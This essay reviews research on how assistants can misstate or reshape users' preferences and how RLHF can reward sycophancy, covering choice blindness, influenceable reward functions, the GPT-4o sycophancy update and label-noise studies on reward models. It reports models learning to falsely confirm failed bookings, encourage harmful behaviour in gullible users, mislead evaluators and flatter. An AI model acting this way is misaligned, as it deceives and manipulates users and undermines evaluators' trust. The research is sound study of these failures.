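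Trust probably matters more. Marchant and colleagues suggest that participants assume experimenters do not make mistakes. Users know that chatbots do, so they should be readier to object. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant still persuaded people 61% of the time after feedback had shown them that its answers to the previous four scientific questions were all wrong. Users have less reason to defer to an assistant about their own preferences than about scientific questions, where it might well know more than they do.

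*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined reactions to manipulative chatbot behaviour. A few participants let odd replies pass because they doubted their own judgement, and one assumed "that's probably just how the LLM works." Their reasons closely resemble those that participants gave Grassi and colleagues for keeping quiet about swaps.

Fluent wording may make a false restatement harder to resist, because it can improve on what the user said. An assistant's summary of a muddled message may be clearer than the original and mostly right, with one wrong detail, whereas a swapped photograph is simply the wrong one. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, readers found the AI's paragraphs much more informative than the writers' own, and many writers felt, probably correctly in some cases, that the AI had expressed their opinion better than they had. Someone still working out what she thinks can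 learn it from a good paraphrase, and neither she nor a researcher can easily distinguish this from accepting a view she did not hold.

### Mistakes and hidden aims

The mistaken Eid holiday and the second snowboard were accidents, but an assistant can also have a hidden aim, such as earning its operator a commission. Researchers have begun to test that kind of influence directly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), for example, tests shopping assistants that promote sponsored products. Users can struggle to tell accidents from deliberate steering. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, even the participants who realised that the assistant was unreliable were undecided about whether it was making errors or following instructions to mislead them.

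Comparing many conversations could reveal more than examining any single one. If an assistant makes mistakes about what people want, it should move some travellers from A to B and others from B to A. If it serves a commercial aim, the errors should mostly favour the hotel that pays. Individual users cannot make this comparison, but the company that runs the assistant can, and so could an auditor with access to its records.

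A consistent direction does not prove intent, however. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which come from three different companies, all made writers seem more extreme and more confident without being asked to. Röttger and colleagues think the most likely cause is training on human ratings, because raters may prefer answers that sound informed, confident and upbeat.

They also tested two ways to correct the problem with 769 new writers. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Generating several drafts and using reward models to pick the one closest to the writer's own position cut it by more than half. But the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and less confident, and writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A developer that judged its assistant by users' preferences would therefore have kept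 the version that misrepresented users' positions more.

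## Training on user ratings and the incentive to change the user

Developers also train assistants on users' approval, which makes the behavior that earned it more common. An assistant can earn a better rating by giving a user more of what she wants, or by changing what she wants to something easier to provide. Training that uses only the rating rewards both in the same way. The assistant can change what she wants without having a plan or motive to do so.

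Researchers first formalised this problem for systems that recommend videos and articles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that such systems gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

### Two ways to please a traveller

Suppose the traveller wants quiet hotels, has an assistant book one for each of five trips, and rates each hotel out of ten. Good quiet hotels are scarce, so she would give the best one available a 6. She would give a lively central hotel a 2. Someone who preferred central hotels would give the central one a 9 and the quiet one a 3. One policy is to book a quiet hotel every time. The other is to book a central hotel for the first trip and describe it in a way that leaves her preferring central hotels from then on.

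| Preference used to score the hotels | Always book quiet hotels | Change her preference and book central hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Her original preference | 5 × 6 = 30 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| The preference she has after the change | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| Whatever she prefers at the time of each trip | 5 × 6 = 30 | 2 + (4 × 9) = 38 |

The first policy scores higher by her original preference, and the second scores higher by her later one. A developer who collects a rating after each trip gets the totals in the bottom row, where the second policy, which changes her preference, scores higher. Its low score on the first trip leaves it behind after two trips (11 to 12), but it is ahead after three (20 to 18).

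Carroll, Foote and colleagues developed a theory of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual mathematical model of a decision-making system has one fixed reward function, which scores each outcome. Theirs has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state" (preferences, beliefs and emotions) a person might be in, and the system's actions can move her between states. A policy influences her if her reward function changes differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences her. The objective in the bottom row meets this definition because only the policy that changes her preference reaches the maximum score of 38.

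Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100, so influencing him raises the total rating if there are at least three steps. They also prove a more general result for a simplified case with two reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person would give higher average ratings than the system could ever get from her unchanged, changing her is the best policy over a long enough period.

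Training only on short interactions rules out slow forms of influence, but it can favour others. Clickbait gets an immediate click and later loses the user's trust, and training that optimises only for the next click does not penalise that loss. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons.

### Whose preference should count

Scoring everything by the user's original preference would fix the problem in the hotel example, but it would also prevent the user from changing her mind. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep him one, and to bring him back if he loses interest. Satisfying an original preference can also change it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant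 helps him become one, and he comes to dislike his life.

Scoring the system by the user's final preference has the opposite fault, since the system can change that preference to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective, because labellers judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Another option is to use the preference the user would have developed without the system, but that gives up on helping her develop a better one. A developer could instead choose the preference he considers correct, but that replaces her judgement with his.

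Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows influence only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as the system doing nothing, whichever preferences they came to have. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only option that meets this condition.

Each of these choices gives one version of a person authority over the others, so none is neutral. Comparing the scores does not settle the matter either. If the system offered Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and then loved, the scores could be identical, and most people would approve. But even without a neutral objective, some influence is less acceptable than others. If an assistant tells the traveller that she chose hotel B, she can object that the statement is false, whichever preference is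 used for scoring.

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the influence instead of choosing a preference. They would cap both the total change a system may cause over a period and the change it may cause in any single step. Someone still has to choose the baseline for measuring the change, and Kanwal and Tran suggest it should depend on context. For an educational assistant, the baseline might be the effect of a human tutor.

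Developers could also collect new ratings regularly, and they have good reason to. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on old judgements may not fit what people want now. However, if the system has changed what people want, they will rate it by their new preferences, so the ratings will favour the change.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of training a model on ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, used the new version to generate more, and repeated the process.

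In the four kinds of conversation, users talked about harmful urges as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, wondered whether to try something risky such as smoking, or asked political questions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in users who rated encouragement highly, and agreeing with extreme political views.

The booking conversations come closest to the hotel example. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to try to make users want the trip less, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

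Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with only a small share of exploitable users. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

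A developer could easily miss this, because standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples improved test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model discouraged users from booking instead.

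The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, including the instructions that made some users reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with exploitable ratings, but not how many real people give such ratings. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. In the therapy and political conversations, the model mostly exploited what users already wanted. Only the booking and risky-advice conversations involved changing what users wanted.

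### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. People then judged 250 tasks in each area. The 35 evaluators of the story answers had three minutes for each and could consult the story. Ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

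| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The story model had become better at inventing or selecting evidence for wrong answers, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own simple tests. The evaluators spent at least as long on these answers as on the earlier ones. Training had made it harder for them to tell whether an answer was correct, but it had not changed their preference, since they wanted correct answers throughout.

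The experiment had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could judge only whether an argument sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

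The replication covered only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers shorten texts in this way. The team had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That situation is real, but the original paper had not mentioned that the texts were shortened or that the stories were withheld.

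The people in the experiment did approve more wrong answers, so the results are evidence that training can favour persuasive answers when neither the model nor the judge has the information to find the right one. The results are poor evidence of how often this happens in well-run RLHF. The critics, including Micah Carroll, do not dispute the underlying incentive. Carroll worked on both the theory of influenceable reward functions and the experiment with simulated users.

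### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Before training, some of the model's possible answers agree with her and others correct her. If the reward model gives the agreeing answers a higher average score, a small amount of training makes agreement more common:

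change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

p is the share of answers that agreed before training, and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. If the model agrees 20% of the time and β times the difference in reward is 0.5, agreement rises by about 8 percentage points. If it agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise by about half a percentage point, so a model that reliably corrects people has little sycophancy to amplify. With stronger training, the average reward can be misleading, because a few flattering answers with very high scores may outweigh many ordinary ones.

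Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction when a factual question includes a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the suggestion and 64 correcting it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, though answers written to instruction may differ from those the model would give unprompted. When the researchers then generated several answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others. Training on human preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

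The difference in reward comes from the labels. A labeller may prefer a response that supports the user, or may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistaken beliefs are a worse problem when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. They have not tested this, but if they are right, ratings from ordinary users would be riskier than labels from independent workers.

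They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. This requires a reliable way to detect the agreement during training. They did not test their version of the penalty in practice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

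The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI was monitoring feedback on the release, among other signals, when it reversed the decision. Ratings can therefore contribute to a problem that other feedback helps to expose, at least when the problem is as conspicuous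 as constant flattery.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behaviour problems even if users in trials liked the model. Neither statement explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. Measuring it would not help in the hotel example, because the traveller whose preference has changed is the more satisfied one.

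In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta described a more direct use of ratings. They trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The researchers combined this model with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting chatbots on real users. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and a version with less weight on hearts received 9.7% more. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the chatbots' tone became more cheerful. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

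Developers now also train on examples generated from written principles. Human feedback still plays a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of them at Anthropic. Outsiders can seldom check its effect. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that companies keep their training methods private, so nobody can verify whether a model reflects the company's instructions to labellers.

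### What a rating cannot penalise

In these cases, ratings failed because people liked being agreed with or could not check what the model told them. Choice blindness suggests that ratings could also fail because users judge an answer against what they believe they wanted. If the traveller accepts that she preferred hotel B, she has no reason to mark down a smooth booking there. Users who do not notice that a preference has changed cannot penalise the change in their ratings. This is an inference from the choice blindness experiments, and none of the training studies tested it.

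The formula from Shapira and colleagues applies to any behaviour, not only agreement. If a preference swap has no effect on ratings, training doesn't remove it. If the new preference is easier to satisfy, ratings go up and training makes swaps more common. In the hotel example, a swap is rated 9 by a traveller who fully adopts the new preference and 2 by one who notices and rates by her old one, while honest service is rated 6. Swaps would therefore get higher ratings on average if fewer than about 43% of users noticed and marked them down.

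That calculation assumes that people who accept a swap adopt the new preference completely. In the Swedish policy experiments, people who had accepted a false answer moved only about halfway towards it after a few minutes. A traveller who moved halfway might give hotel B 5.5, and honest service would then get higher ratings even if nobody noticed the swap. Covert detection also weakens the inference, since a user who notices the swap but finds it awkward to contradict the assistant may still press a thumbs-down button in private. A user who still needs quiet to sleep may also rate hotel B poorly without remembering that she never chose it.

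The closest evidence from real use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these three problems received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

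This fits the idea that people approve of influence they would later reject, but does not establish it. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical. Some may also have knowingly preferred to let the assistant decide.

An experiment could test the inference directly. Researchers would record what users wanted, have an assistant misstate it to a randomly chosen half of them, and then ask everyone to rate the assistant. If the inference is right, users who accept the misstatement should rate the assistant about as highly as users in the other half do, much as some secretly steered users still call their adviser helpful. Lower ratings from misinformed users who didn't object would be evidence against the inference.

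A second experiment would train one assistant on those ratings and another on how well the result matched each user's recorded preference. If the inference is right, the first assistant would misstate preferences more often than the second, mainly in favour of options that are easier to provide. Developers could look for the same pattern in their own records by comparing what users first asked for with what the assistant later said they wanted, before and after training on ratings. If the errors became no more frequent and did not favour the easier options, either the incentive would be too weak to matter in practice or something else in training would be counteracting it.

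## Swapped preference labels: the 2026 tests on people, AI judges and reward models

Developers can avoid some of the problems with users' ratings by having paid labellers or an LLM judge compare responses. Wu tested both for choice blindness, then measured how much wrong labels harm a reward model.

### Swapping a labeller's choice

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Each participant read 20 short conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference labels, and picked the better of two AI responses for each. After ten of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify their choice. The heading was true on six of these trials. The other four were swap trials, which showed the response the participant had just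 rejected. The page left out the response's letter and the other response, so participants had to rely on their memory of the text.

They objected on 18 of the 200 swap trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. The rate is a little lower than the 13% found for faces in 2005 and far lower than the rates for moral opinions. Such a low rate is plausible because few people have strong feelings about two short answers to a stranger's question.

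Two language models classified a justification as a detection only if it explicitly stated that the response was not the one the participant had selected. The models agreed on every trial, which is unsurprising for such a simple task. Under this strict rule, a participant who saw the wrong response and complained only about its quality counted as confabulating.

In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who had never objected described the swap. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, they make up 40% of the participants. As in earlier experiments, it is unclear whether these nine had noticed the swap at the time. Wu thinks this doesn't matter for training, because a labeller who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same record as one who misses it.

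### Where the reasons came from

Wu also had language models compare each justification with both responses to see which one it described.

| Category | Share of swap trials | What the justification contained |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 9.0% | An explicit objection |
| Recall | 34.5% | Details of the response the participant had chosen |
| Accepted | 21.0% | Details of the swapped response |
| Generic | 35.5% | Only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" |

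The "accepted" cases are the clearest confabulations. One participant was given two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star and picked the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other, in which Lucifer is itself a planet, and she praised it for being specific and accurate.

Such cases were less common than justifications that described the original choice. Wu attributes the latter to implicit memory, meaning that participants retained their real reasons without realising that the response had changed. A simpler possibility is that participants, having just read two responses and picked one, already knew their reasons and typed them without rereading the page. They would then have given their real reasons and missed the swap because they never looked.

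The coding classified all 182 undetected swaps as confabulated, but only the 42 "accepted" cases are good evidence of confabulation. Even that count is somewhat uncertain, because three more language models re-examined the category and reclassified 13 trials. Wu recommends that people check a sample.

### What the 91% means for existing labels

The swaps came after the participants had chosen, so the 91% is not an error rate for existing labels. It also does not show that the choices were arbitrary, because in about a third of the swap trials the participant could still give a specific reason that fitted their original choice.

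The experiment shows that labellers rarely correct a false record of their choice. If a software fault stored the opposite response, a developer could not count on discovering it by asking labellers to justify the recorded choice. Wu describes a real scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of preference data. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. The ratings came from a language model, GPT-4, so there were no human labellers who could have noticed the error.

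The 91% may also be a poor estimate of what professional labellers would miss. Their software often keeps both responses on the screen, which makes a swap much easier to see. They also usually don't have to write justifications, a step that Wu notes could make people read more carefully or just push them to write something. The statistical uncertainty is modest by comparison. The calculated range is 86% to 94%, and it should probably be a little wider because each person contributed four trials.

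Wu adds that accepting a swap could change a labeller's preference, as it did in the experiments with faces and political opinions, but did not test this. Because a labeller usually judges each pair only once, a changed preference would seldom enter the data unless it affected how she judged later pairs.

### Telling AI judges that they chose the other response

If people overlook false records of their choices, a developer might prefer an LLM judge. A language model's only record of an earlier choice is normally the text of the conversation, so testing a model is like testing a person who can scroll up and reread it.

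Wu gave 200 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF to each of 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. For each pair, the model chose a response and explained why. Wu then calmly replied as if it had chosen the other one ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made that response stronger. In another version, the model first answered with only the letter of its choice. In a third, Wu stated the choice correctly but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider.

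| Second message | Reasoning visible? | How often models went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of the choice | Yes | At most 1.5% of the time for nine models, and 4.1% to 33.0% for the other six |
| False statement of the choice | No | Significantly more often for four of the 15 models, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 51.7% |
| True statement with pressure to reconsider | Yes | 91.4% of the time for the median model |

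The median for social pressure covers 13 models, because a programming error had combined pressure with a false statement for the other two.

Most models caught the false statement easily when their reasoning was visible. Wu argues that some did this by matching the statement against their earlier text, which is not genuine self-monitoring. The results for DeepSeek-R1 and three others support that, but six models almost always caught the false statement with or without their reasoning, and one did better without it. Where models accepted the statement more often without their reasoning, forgetting cannot be the cause, because the letter of the original choice was still in the conversation.

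Giving in to pressure is sycophancy rather than choice blindness, because nobody misstated the model's choice and the message offered no argument. A model that rejects a false account of what it chose may still change its choice when someone disagrees.

Models also accepted false statements more often when Wu classed their preference as weak, meaning that the model had picked the response the human labeller rejected. A model can disagree with a labeller and still be sure of its choice, so this is only indirect evidence that uncertain judgements are easier to overturn.

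These results have little bearing on automated labelling as developers usually do it. An LLM judge typically receives a pair, gives a verdict and gets no reply, so nobody can misstate its choice or press it to change its verdict. The results matter more where a judge's verdict can be discussed, or where an assistant has to keep track of what it recommended.

Wu's test paired an accurate record with a false message about it, whereas Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered the record itself. While 19 openly available models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", so each model continued from text it had not produced. Some models remarked on the odd word in nearly half their answers and others in only 1%, but fewer than one answer in a thousand contained a statement that a word had been replaced.

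When models commented on the strange word, they usually attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. One apologised for writing "Rowboat" and supplied what it had supposedly meant to say. This resembles human confabulation, but a model has some reason to treat the word as its own, since its text is normally a reliable record of what it wrote. The constant substitutions also disrupted most answers, and Cetoli did not test the largest models. Still, an LLM judge may be no better than a labeller at recognising that a record has been altered.

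### How flipped labels shrink a reward margin

A flipped label records the rejected response as the preferred one. To see what such labels do to a reward model, it helps to know the formula that most reward models use, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 80% of labels favour A, the odds are 4 to 1, and the formula gives a reward margin equal to the natural logarithm of those odds (the log-odds), about 1.39. If the labels are evenly split, the two scores are equal.

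Suppose that a share p of people prefer A and that a share s of all labels then flip at random. A label favours A if the labeller preferred A and the label stayed as it was, or if she preferred B and it flipped:

share of labels favouring A = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + s(1 − 2p)

| Labels flipped | Labels favouring A if 80% prefer it | Margin | Labels favouring A if 55% prefer it | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
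| None | 80% | 1.39 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 74% | 1.05 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.75 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 62% | 0.49 | 52% | 0.08 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

A's margin shrinks as more labels are flipped, but A stays ahead until half of them are. At 30%, a reward model with unlimited labels would still rank every pair correctly, but the smaller majority is harder to distinguish from chance when labels are limited. For the close pair, flipping 30% of the labels reduces A's lead over an even split from five percentage points to two, so a developer would need about six times as many labels to detect it.

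Flipped labels do damage when they obscure a weak preference and the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. Shrinking every margin in proportion does no harm in itself, because choosing the highest-scoring response depends only on the order of the scores, and a developer can compensate for smaller differences by training the assistant more strongly on them.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

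Wu tested this with 56 reward models trained on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. Some used the language model DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and others used Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. In the main test, Wu randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, then checked each reward model on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

Wu estimates that the average margin halved when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Under the formula, the margin should halve when about 22% of labels are flipped for a pair on which 80% of people agree, and at no more than 25% for any pair. DeBERTa's figure fits this reasonably well. Gemma's is higher than the formula allows for a perfectly fitted model, so something else about its training must have mattered. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, but a comparison of two models that also differ in design cannot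 establish that.

Accuracy changed much less. The share of test pairs on which the DeBERTa reward model agreed with the label fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. Wu rightly warns that a developer who monitors accuracy would miss the corruption. But a small fall in accuracy also partly reflects limited damage, because accuracy measures ranking and random flips leave most rankings intact.

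Accuracy can conceal some changes, though. In 11.3% of test pairs, DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels flipped preferred a different response than DeBERTa trained on unaltered labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy score, because some moved towards the test labels and others away from them. Two training runs on identical data would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips probably don't account for the whole 11.3%. The models trained on flipped labels also relied more on superficial features. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with no labels flipped to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

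The effect depended heavily on which labels Wu flipped. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, DeBERTa's preference changed on 23% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the smallest margins changed it on 40%, close to the 44% from flipping half of all labels at random. Wu explains that small-margin pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns, and argues that labellers are also most likely to accept a swap on these pairs.

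This was a worst case, however, because every label in the chosen group was flipped. Labellers who cannot tell two responses apart will choose roughly at random and get about half of the close pairs right. They would have to consistently prefer the worse response to do the damage Wu measured.

The last test measured the effect of using a corrupted reward model for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used the corrupted reward models to choose among them, and judged the results with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Without flips, selection raised the judged quality by 0.335 points on that model's scale. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and vanished at 50%.

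A complete loss at 50% is unavoidable, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which response is better. The corrupted models also gave their chosen responses higher scores as N increased, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. But the highest of 64 scores will nearly always be higher than the highest of two, whatever the scores measure, so rising scores are not evidence of improvement even when the labels are good.

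Wu did not train an assistant on the corrupted scores, but Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu trained assistants on flipped labels in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference labels without a separate reward model, and compared these assistants with one trained on the original labels. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The assistants scored 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

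Other tests of reward models had similar results. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that a standard reward model got steadily worse when 10% to 20% of the labels were flipped and fell to chance at 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%. Because a random label is right about half the time, this amounts to flipping roughly 12.5% of the labels.

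### Errors that all point the same way

Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but consistent ones do not. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed every example with lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted one as better. Adding these pairs, which made up 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5% and its preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

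A reward model can therefore tolerate many random flips and still pick up a bias from less than 1% of its data. The experiment's design made the bias easier to pick up, because after filtering, the model could learn about lists or bold text only from the added pairs. In ordinary data, other labels might counteract them.

LLM judges make consistent errors of this kind. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of responses that were identical except for bold text, it favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time. Replacing labellers with such a judge would remove some random variation but add a preference that more data would not average out.

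People's expectations can also shift their labels in a consistent direction. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that changing people's beliefs about an AI system's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who trusts the car may prefer the short road, but it is dangerous to teach that preference to a car that drives badly.

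### How consistent labellers are

Wu's participants also provided some direct evidence about the quality of existing labels. Their choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original labellers about 63% of the time.

Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were already noisy, which looks low. If every pair has a right answer, and two people make independent mistakes equally often, 63% agreement means each is wrong about a quarter of the time. But some pairs may have no right answer, because labellers value different things or the responses are equally good. Agreement also depends on the material. In *TaP* (2025), people comparing responses to 300 other prompts agreed almost 80% of the time.

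How often a labeller agrees with herself is more informative than how often she agrees with others, because differences in values between people cannot explain why she changes her own answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so the remaining 32% were not all reversals, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. But the participants had asked these questions themselves, so one would expect their preferences to be fairly settled.

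Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels do not record a preference. They distinguish constructed preferences, which may contain some information about what a person values, from "non-attitudes", the answers people give when they have no opinion but the task requires one. If someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, it can make sense to train on her labels as a weak preference for A, but a non-attitude contains no preference for a model to learn.

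Their evidence comes from two public datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person had scored a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions do not apply to labels in general. Among all 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges scored by the same person, about 20% differed by 15 points or more.

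The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues examined three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. A person's ratings of the two wordings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two wordings of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

People who were more consistent than the median also rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

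This shows that choosing which raters to trust can change what a model learns about harm, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 will look very consistent whether or not she reads carefully, and this alone could link consistency with high ratings. Removing raters at random would also overturn some narrow majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also accept that choosing between two responses can be easier than rating harm on a scale, so preference labels may be more reliable than these ratings.

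Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as the explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content of the conversation. In PRISM, all inconsistent scores for generic exchanges looked like non-attitudes, while most of those for questions about values looked like constructed preferences. The researchers also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

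### Training that allows for flipped labels

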